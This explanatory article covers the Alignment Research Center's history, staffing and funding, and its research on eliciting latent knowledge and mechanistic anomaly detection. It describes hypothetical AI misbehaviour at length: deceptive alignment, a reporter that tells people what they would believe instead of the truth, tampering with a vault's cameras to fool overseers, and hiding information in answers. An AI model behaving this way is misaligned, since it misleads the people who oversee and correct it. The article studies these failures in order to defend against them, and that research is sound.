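# How the Alignment Research Center's theory agenda moved from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

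## What is the Alignment Research Center, who has run it and who has paid for it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, California. It looks for ways to make AI systems safe and honest even when they are far more capable than people. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, founded it in 2021. ARC also had a second team that tested what existing AI models could do, which is now a separate organization called METR. The remaining theory group has about five full-time researchers, and their work is mostly mathematical. A visitor who spent two weeks with them in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC was known for being unusually abstract for its field.

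The goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is intent alignment, which means training machine learning systems to be helpful and honest. Such systems can behave as though they were pursuing goals, and a powerful one could do great harm if it were trying to manipulate or deceive people. ARC expects that modern training methods would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough. Developers might adapt before the failures became catastrophic, but ARC thinks the risk would be lower if they had better methods well in advance.

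### How training works, and what it leaves unsettled

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a passage of text turned into numbers, and computes an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The output also depends on a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. In symbols, the network is f_θ, where θ is the full list of weights, and f_θ(x) is its output on the input x.

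Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers start from random values and choose a loss, which is a number that is high when an output is bad and low when it is good. Then they run gradient descent. At each step a computer takes a batch of training inputs, works out how the average loss over that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that brings the loss down:

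θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here L(θ) is the average loss, ∇L(θ) is the list of its slopes (one per weight), and η is a small number that sets the step size. After enough steps, the average loss is low and the network does its task well, but the procedure gives no explanation of how the network does it.

Developers usually measure how good the finished network is by running it on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. This is called random sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling. It requires no understanding of the network, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as many samples gives one more decimal digit of accuracy.

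That works well for averages but poorly for rare events. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million. A test on a million random requests will find no dangerous answers about nine times in ten. If it finds none, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a million. A service that used this model to handle a billion requests a day would produce about a hundred dangerous answers in that time.

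More fundamentally, sampling gives information only about the kind of input the tester draws. Suppose two networks give the same good answers on every training input, one because it is disposed to be helpful and the other because it is still in training and would act otherwise once training ended. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. Both networks have the same average loss, so the loss doesn't steer gradient descent toward the helpful one. No number of samples from the training inputs will tell them apart, and any difference that exists before deployment is in their weights.

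ARC's theory team has always looked for a way to use what is inside a trained model. Its approach has changed several times, and the stages overlap.

| Period | What the theory team worked on |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows |
| From 2022 | Heuristic arguments: structured reasons for an estimate that fall short of proof |
| From late 2022 | Mechanistic anomaly detection: noticing when a model behaves well for an unusual reason |
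| 2023 to early 2025 | Testing and sharpening the idea of an explanation of a model's behavior |
| From 2024 | Low probability estimation: estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to sample |
| Since 2025 | Trying to match or beat random sampling at predicting what a network does |

ARC presents all this as one project. It still refers readers to its first report, on eliciting latent knowledge, for its broader agenda and way of working. It describes formal explanations of neural networks as the most promising approach to that agenda.

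### The theory team

Christiano has a PhD in statistical learning theory from the University of California, Berkeley. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. While there he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. He wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* on April 27, 2021, that he was now working on ARC full time.

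Mark Xu joined Christiano early. Both names appear on a 2021 hiring notice and on the first technical report in the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of posts by and about the group on a discussion site for alignment researchers. By 2023 Jacob Hilton was signing the hiring notices with them. Hilton had a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and had worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers. Eric Neyman came from Columbia University, where his doctoral subject, according to MATS's *Eric Neyman*, was algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, roughly the study of how to gather and combine probability estimates.

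The group has recruited slowly. In 2023 it opened a hiring round for researchers with a theoretical background. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of the organization's tax filings, records that the theory program hired two people and hosted five visiting researchers that year. In January 2024 the Alignment Research Center updated its hiring post to say it had paused hiring.

Grantable, a website that republishes data from nonprofit tax filings, lists five theory researchers on ARC's full-time payroll for 2024: Hilton, Xu, Neyman, Victor Lecomte and David Matolcsi. In late 2026, ARC's own list of full-time researchers has Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer, the physicist who invited the visitor of late 2025. The team is about the size it was two years earlier, but three of the five people on the 2024 payroll are no longer listed, which is a lot of turnover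 for a group whose results build on one another over years.

Dates are missing for most of the departures. ARC already described Matolcsi as a former researcher when it introduced his series of posts on its research vision and the obstacles to it. George Robinson's role is less clear. ARC names him among the people behind some of its recent work, but that list mixes staff, visitors and outside collaborators, and he is not on the current staff page.

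Visitors and collaborators matter more to ARC than the size of its staff suggests. The same credit list includes Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar, none of whom is on the staff page either. A count of full-time researchers therefore understates how many people have worked on the agenda, though it is hard to say by how much.

### The evaluations team and its departure

ARC's fastest growth came from ARC Evals, an evaluations project it started in 2022 under Beth Barnes. The project tested whether language models could carry out realistic tasks on their own, and it examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. This was empirical work on existing systems, while the theory team was asking what would hold for systems that nobody had yet built.

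The two teams shared a legal entity and payroll, and evaluations staff soon made up most of the payroll. ARC had 8 employees at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect, another aggregator of filings. Cause IQ lists 28 for 2023, which may include people who stayed for only part of the year. Since the theory program hired only two people in 2023, most of the increase must have been in evaluations.

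METR announced on September 19, 2023 that ARC Evals planned to become an independent organization. On December 4 it took its present name, which stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and described the move as the end of an incubation period at ARC. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filing for 2024, shows that six people at METR were also paid by a related organization that year. One of them is Kyle Scott, who has handled operations and finances for both METR and ARC. Scott received $94,127 from the related organization, exactly the amount Grantable shows ARC paying Scott in 2024. The related organization is therefore almost certainly ARC, which must still have been paying some of METR's staff into 2024.

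### Who has led it

Christiano ran ARC until he went into government. According to his short biography, he became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluates advanced AI models, and held the same post at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARC's tax filing for 2023 lists him as president, and the one for 2024 lists him as a board member working 15 minutes a week, with Hilton as full-time president. Hilton was thus in charge when ARC adopted random sampling as its yardstick in 2025.

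In August 2026 Christiano returned as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano planned to grow ARC quickly and gave it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC advertised for a chief of staff and for an automation lead, an engineer who would build tools so that language models could take over more of the technical work. It planned another hiring round, for researchers, within months.

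The board members are Christiano, Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Daniel Dewey also sat on the board in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, an earlier treasurer, served without pay. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that has supported ARC since 2022.

In September 2026, a month after Christiano returned, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He also attends the operating company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor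 a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

He therefore leads ARC, sits on the board of a leading AI developer's parent and remains a technical adviser at CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He was once a board member and technical adviser at METR, but those ties have ended, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. ARC's research does not involve grading any company's models, so the conflict of interest is narrower than it would be for an evaluator. The more likely problem for ARC is that he will have less time for it. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. On that view, a small theory group has very little time to finish its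 work.

### Who has paid for it

ARC's accounts for its first four years, as Grantable, Intellispect and Cause IQ give them, show one sharp rise and then a separation.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | $323,598 |
| 2022 | about $4.5 million | about $1.4 million | not given |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,411,763 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | $3,691,533 |

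Almost all of ARC's money came from foundations and donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for general support, one of $265,000 in March 2022 and one of $1,250,000 over two years in November 2022. Its list of grants to ARC has no other entries.

Also in 2022, ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to the exchange's customers and creditors. It set the money aside and promised to return it once the bankruptcy proceedings made clear how. ARC called this an easy decision because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace the money, but said the decision was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants. In 2024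 it reported that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

The largest published grants came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur. In the second half of 2022, the fund recommended $2,179,000 for ARC's general support (*SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*, 2022). In the next round, it recommended $3,247,000 for the evaluations team alone (*SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023).

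Two other entries in the public record are almost certainly not additional money for evaluations. Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 for the evaluations team from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, and Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) announces $1,401,000 for the same purpose. Together they equal exactly the $3,247,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in early 2023. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute funded that round, so each probably paid part of the recommended sum, with Tallinn's share passing through Founders Pledge.

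On that reading, donors earmarked about $3.2 million for evaluations. Before the separation, none of the published grants was earmarked for theory. The remaining $5.2 million or so was general support, which ARC could spend on either team: the two Open Philanthropy grants, the 2022 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that supports effective altruism projects. There is no public breakdown of how ARC divided this money. Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center* lists Hilton and Xu from theory, and Barnes and a colleague from evaluations, among ARC's best-paid staff for 2023. It also lists Christiano, with a salary of zero.

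ARC transferred $4,553,935, a large part of its money, to METR when METR left. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists the purpose of the payment as "program spin-off". Kindora dates the transfer to 2025 and Grantable to 2024. The 2024 date is more likely, because Kindora's spending and asset figures for ARC match Grantable's for 2024, and both sites are evidently using the same filing.

ARC's theory work cost somewhere between about $1.1 million and $4.5 million in 2024. The lower figure is what the five theory researchers on the payroll earned, before benefits, office space, visitors or computing. The upper figure is ARC's total expenses, excluding the transfer. It is too high because ARC was still paying some of METR's people, and it may also include the repayment to the FTX estate. Even so, it is well below the $8.2 million METR spent that year, and in August 2026 METR reported about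 $71 million in new commitments over six months.

Since the separation, grants to ARC have in effect funded theory, and few of them are on public record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $197,000 for ARC's general support and, separately, $204,000 for METR. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $548,000 for METR and has no entry for ARC. The missing entry is weak evidence that ARC received no grant, because the fund publishes most but not all of its recommendations. ARC may also not have applied.

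None of these funders lists a grant to ARC for 2025 or 2026. ARC ended 2024 with $3.7 million in assets, enough to pay the salaries of that year's five researchers for about three years if it had no other costs. Because it did have other costs and was hiring again by the autumn of 2026, it has probably raised money since 2024 from donors who have not announced it.

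## What was the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and how did the team attack it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, rather than what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it to make predictions but does not state it. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show may have to work out that someone is going to hack the camera, even if nothing in the predicted video reveals the hack. In 2021 and 2022, ARC's theory team looked for a training method that would make such a model report the hack.

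### Honest answers and predicted answers

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described alternating between thinking of a training algorithm that might produce an AI that does roughly what its developers want, and trying to tell a plausible story in which the same algorithm produces an AI that strategically deceives them and resists correction. One such story was enough to reject the algorithm, even if it was unlikely, as long as it was consistent with itself and with the known facts about the world.

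Christiano applied that test to his own stories. In one of them, an AI models the world atom by atom and never connects its model to the concepts people use to judge its plans. He noticed that this story is impossible as told, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the same problem arose if the AI used a simpler model that was still alien to people, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

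Later that year, Christiano (2021) applied the method to honesty in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He started from the simplest plan he could think of, in which developers train an AI to do some task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The training questions are only ones that people can answer reliably. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement. Developers hope it would mention the merger when asked, because it has learned to put its picture of the world into words. It may instead have learned to predict what a person would answer. Both habits score well in training, but they give different answers to questions that a person could not have answered alone.

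Christiano saw two reasons why training might favor a model that predicts what people would say over one that answers honestly. People make mistakes when they label data, and a model that predicts people reproduces those mistakes, so it gets a lower loss. A model may also need to predict people for its main task, and it can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas answering honestly requires new machinery to translate its internal representations into language.

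Christiano tried to fix this with a training method that first learns the translation and then fills in the model's representation of people, requiring the two to agree on a small set of correct answers. The translation makes the model more complex, but it also narrows down what people can be like, which might reduce complexity enough to make up for the increase. He did not think he had succeeded. Evan Hubinger (2021) reported in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that his work with Christiano had found numerous problems with the method and ways to patch some of them.

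The difficulty remains even when the model has no other reason to predict people. Christiano (2021), in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, showed why with a little notation. Let s be a possible course of events as people conceive of it, P(s) its probability in their eyes, and O(s) the video that it would produce. An ideal person who is asked the question q after seeing the video ω works out which events could lie behind ω, and answers from that:

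HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI has its own versions of these things, s′, P′ and O′. It might think in terms of continuously moving parts where people think of objects. To answer honestly, it must work out what happened in its own terms and then apply a translation c, which turns each s′ into the matching s:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Suppose a hacked camera shows a cat in an empty room. If the AI has worked out that someone hacked the camera, c translates that fact into human terms, and the honest answer is that there is no cat. HumanAnswer depends only on the video, so its answer is "cat". Computing HumanAnswer requires only the two world models, while computing the honest answer also requires c, which may be very complicated. A training process that favors simple solutions could therefore favor HumanAnswer over the honest answer.

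### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published that December, was the team's main statement of the problem. Its central example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the building's many sensors and actuators, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video that the camera will record if the vault takes those actions. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video rates best.

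Some actions would let a thief take the diamond but keep the camera showing it on its pedestal. The predicted video looks perfect, so the search may well select those actions. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict what the camera would show once it stopped showing the real room. In that sense, the predictor knows that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues proposed to elicit this knowledge with a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to the people who supply the answers.

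To work out what the reporter might learn, the team assumed that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, it can be used to compute probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have one variable for what is at each point in space. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

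A reporter called the direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is. Another reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer in the training data |
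|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a fake scene | "No" | "Yes" | None, because people cannot tell |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever there is training data, so training cannot distinguish them, just as it cannot distinguish a helpful network from a deceptively aligned one. Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a language model that has learned to say whatever its questioner is most likely to believe, and that answers yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

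### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues searched for a better method through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the people might reason, and the builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may object that this scenario is inconsistent. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new counterexample. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

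To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. A good sign of this is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event didn't happen. The team had no formal definition of knowledge, but thought they could do without one as long as every strategy failed in cases nobody would dispute. They also required strategies to be competitive, meaning that training an honest model may take only slightly more computation than training the same model without regard to honesty.

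### Better training data

In the baseline, people label the data by judging only what they see on video. A trusted person could improve the labels by operating the vault, trying to fool the onlookers and then labeling what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as not safe, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates the onlooker but not the direct translator.

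The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator, which draws the best conclusions it can from human concepts. It checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9, so its answers match the operator's labels. But a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person understands. The thorough simulator would miss that attack, and the training data cannot contain it, because no human operator could have carried it out.

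The builder can then try to widen human understanding by having AI assistants run experiments, find arguments and teach people until the operators understand attacks of that kind too. Researchers have proposed ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these work. In their counterexample, reaching that understanding costs too much. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, while the assistants would have to acquire it through something like science, in steps that people can follow. Christiano's team compared training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The model that explains could cost far more. A competitive budget would then run out before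 people understood everything the predictor knows, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed people that the budget allows.

Instead of doing the science themselves, people could have a computer search directly for the changes to their world model that would most improve their predictions. Christiano and others call this imitative generalization. It might find knowledge with as little computation as gradient descent, but the best predictive model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted that model could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. The team used the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching such a model to human concepts, since an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The rest of their work on eliciting latent knowledge focused on this task.

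### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Since none of these datasets separated the two reporters, the authors turned to differences in how the reporters work inside. A developer can add a penalty, called a regularizer, to the loss:

total loss = L(r) + λ · R(r)

L(r) is the error of the reporter r on the training questions, R(r) is the penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. L(r) is the same for both reporters, so training will favor the one with the smaller R(r). The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

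A penalty on complexity can favor the direct translator when the predictor is small, but it favors the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary between two sets of concepts, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. If the predictor describes the world in terms of physical fields, for example, a translator that counts the people in a room may first have to identify atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies.

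Penalizing computation time gives the builder a better chance. A human simulator must reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Looking things up can be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, but simulating a person might also become harder as the problems get harder. To win, the breaker has to assume that the training questions never require very difficult reasoning. Some real problems are hopeless, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but those may defeat both reporters and so favor neither. Christiano and colleagues considered the breaker's counterexample their weakest up to that point. A clever dataset might contain problems that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little, but they left finding one as an open problem.

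The team also tried to use the order in which the predictor computes its results. The predictor should infer that a thief takes the diamond before it infers what the camera shows afterwards, so penalizing a reporter for relying on late results should favor one that bases its answer on the theft itself. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera so well that no clue can ever appear, and who will take the diamond only if that succeeds. When the thief rigs the camera, the theft is still uncertain, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or the human belief will therefore stop early and answer "Yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe.

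Another penalty increases with the number of different predictors a reporter could work with. A human simulator would work with many, since it only needs to find the video, while a dictionary fits only one. But a bad reporter could look just as specialized by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, such as a simulation of countless atoms under a few physical laws.

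Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. If someone tampers with the camera in two nearly identical scenes, but visibly in only one, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and a person who compared the two answers might become suspicious. To avoid this, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent over an enormous number of possible scenes, and it might take less computation to be honest. The breaker replies that a reporter only has to pass the checks that people can apply. The computation needed for that may depend mainly on the human model, so for a complicated enough predictor it would still be less than the computation needed to translate. The team described this argument as "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might yet give honesty a large advantage.

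### Why demand a worst-case solution?

ARC did not claim that these scenarios were likely. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another, so they wanted one that would work however far developers scaled up their models and whatever the models learned. They also expected this requirement to speed up research. They could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and they could use very simple imaginary models, because a worst-case method has to work on those too.

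Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that the task might be impossible, and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story about how it would fail at 25–50%. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. Even a strategy that looked good on paper would need practical work taking orders of magnitude more effort than the theory.

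Many people told Christiano that any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He answered that questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why there is none, and he would have been happy with either. Some objected that real neural networks do not reason as neatly as the ones in his stories. He replied that he had seen no alignment method that works because a model is messy, so a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too. A third objection was that a "plausible story" is vague, while a theorist's worst case is usually a precise object, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. He granted much of this, but pointed out that cryptographers also started with informal stories about how a secret might leak before they had exact definitions.

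Rohin Shah, who supported the general method, commented on the same post to ask how Christiano decided that a failure story was compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano said his bar was low, since he counted a story as plausible until someone proved otherwise. This low bar is the method's main weakness as a guide to practice. The breaker can defeat strategies so easily that even a long list of defeats gives developers little evidence about which strategies would fail on the models they actually build.

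Another commenter objected from the opposite side to Christiano's description of severe misalignment as a strange and extreme failure. The commenter argued that it is the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch a design that avoids it. Christiano reworded the passage but kept his view. He compared the problem to a malicious file that takes over a computer when someone unzips it. That can easily happen if programmers take no precautions, but it still looks like something they can rule out altogether by writing the code properly.

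People assume the worst for different reasons and, according to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, often conflate them, which made the debate harder to follow. One reason, highlighted in a comment on the same post, is unrelated to danger and is that worst cases are often much easier to think about than realistic ones. ARC relied on this reason as well as on its fear of sudden failure.

It was also unclear whether solving ELK would be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, which came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes predictors for which even a direct translator would answer "Yes" regardless of where the diamond was, although the plan under review contained all the information needed to locate it.

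### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new. The top prize was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. According to Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. ARC's staff then consisted of Christiano and Xu.

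ARC received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, about a fifth of its 2022 spending. Nobody won $50,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $20,000 for Sam Marks and $10,000 for Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

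Several early proposals relied on extra sensors or experiments. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that hidden cameras fail because a human simulator can predict their readings too, and then give the answer of a person who has seen them all. Asking an AI for an experiment that exposes tampering fails because the experiment might itself do the tampering. One could then trust only short experiments, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new evidence. ARC supposed that exposing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. Exposing 2,100 steps of tampering would then take 200 steps, while fresh tampering takes little more than 100, so the most heavily tampered-with vault would look the safest.

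The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be more useful, because a human simulator's answers leave out whatever people cannot see. ARC objected that a reporter could encode extra information in its choice of words. Contestants responded by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC then pointed out that a person who has watched the video still doesn't know many facts about the scene, so a reporter could encode the information in a consistent but false version of those facts.

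Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might take one second to put a false picture in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until the swap happens between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change from one theft to the next, while the human simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe" as soon as the swap is too fast to see. The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. Developers can compare the predictor's internal states, but if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the state even though the new sentence describes a very different world.

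Some contestants suggested letting the reporter see only a few of the predictor's internal values, or a compressed version of them. But determining what people will believe sometimes takes fewer values than determining the truth, and the best compression might keep only what a person would have concluded. ARC admitted that it was unclear whether a computer could carry out that compression in practice. Others wanted to train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, hoping that honesty, once learned, would be easier to keep than to replace. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that begins to use an entirely new way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter would have to learn to translate the new method from scratch, and learning to simulate a person could be easier.

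ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. A prize meant only that a proposal had survived the published counterexamples, and ARC had a new counterexample to each of the main families of winning proposals.

### What would have counted as success?

Christiano and colleagues' formal goal was a model that runs about as fast as the ordinary version, does its main task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The model would not have to explain ideas that people lack or settle borderline cases. If someone secretly replaced a chair with an identical one, the model would be wrong to say that the chair had simply been there all along, but it would not have to explain philosophically what makes a chair the same chair. They thought such answers might be enough for safety,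 because people who can tell whether they are really safe and free to think can leave harder questions to their future selves.

They would also have valued a test case on which every strategy they could think of failed, and which undermined their intuition that the problem was solvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture at 25%. His coauthors held different views, but as a group they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress toward either solving the problem or understanding why it is hard.

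They were optimistic partly because of how the game had gone. At first they had thought the main difficulty was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator, and several of their penalties now seemed to do that in the simplest cases. They were much less sure how much work remained. A predictor might contain processes that learn or pursue goals of their own, which a Bayes net leaves out, and they could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. One lead they listed was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, since the reasons might differ between a direct translator and a human simulator. ARC's next project, mechanistic anomaly detection, also looks for differences in the reasons behind a model's outputs.

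## Why did the team turn from an honest reporter to detecting unusual mechanisms, and what came of it?

During 2022 ARC's theory team largely stopped looking for a training loss that would produce an honest reporter. It began studying how to notice when a model gives its usual output for an unusual reason, which it called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). In November, Christiano (2022) described the change in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* and said the work was joint with Xu. The goal was still to reveal what a model knows. A developer who can tell that a camera shows a diamond for an unusual reason has much of what an honest reporter would have provided.

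### Why look at reasons?

The penalties meant to favor the direct translator over the human simulator all depended on how the predictor or the people happened to reason. In a comment on his post, Christiano described these attempts as simple options that avoided philosophical problems and complicated new machinery, and said the team had now "given up on the easy outs".

The new approach starts from the predictor's success at forecasting. When the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe, it forecasts a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels must form an image of a diamond, several cameras must show it from consistent angles, and it must keep its shape and position from one frame to the next. Christiano assumed that such a pattern has an explanation in the model's weights and inputs, however the model was trained.

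Suppose developers also have a set of trusted scenarios in which nobody tampers with anything. In these scenarios, the pattern arises because the model represents a diamond that stays put, even if no person would recognize the terms it uses. If someone fakes the video, the pattern arises because the faker designed it to look right. The predictor has to represent the tampering, so its internal workings should differ between the two cases. A method that compared the reasons for the pattern could then distinguish a diamond that is safe from one that only appears safe. It would not require translating the model's concepts into human ones or labeling cases that people cannot judge.

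The change also made experiments easier, because existing models provided hard cases of anomaly detection but none of eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the language model writing the story doesn't know the answer, or because the model is portraying the character as ignorant or lying. Researchers could test a detector on many such pairs of causes.

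This approach depends on what counts as an explanation. Nobody could expect to prove that a complicated predictor keeps diamonds in place, so ARC wanted a heuristic argument, a structured reason that falls short of proof. Christiano thought that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing hypotheses about how a network works, might serve instead. At the time, ARC devoted about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them to detect anomalies.

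### The procedure, and the tampered camera

Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on the input x, such as a score for how safe the diamond looks in the predicted video. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted dataset D, in which the diamond looks safe only when it is safe.
2. Find an explanation π of why f behaves as it does on D.
3. On a new input x\*, work out how much of the difference between f(x\*) and the average of f on D comes from the mechanisms in π.
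4. If π leaves too much unexplained, flag the input, so that developers can reject the plan or stop the model.

In the vault, the explanation π might be that the image is stable because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief feeds the cameras a false picture, they no longer pick up that light, so π does not account for the image and the detector flags it. If the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the atoms in front of the camera have changed, and the image looks stable only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be flagged, because a diamond's atoms normally stay in place when disturbances are too small to move them, whereas the swap is a very large disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suggested that if a thief's action leaves the diamond on camera for the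 normal reason, one might as well define that action as not stealing it.

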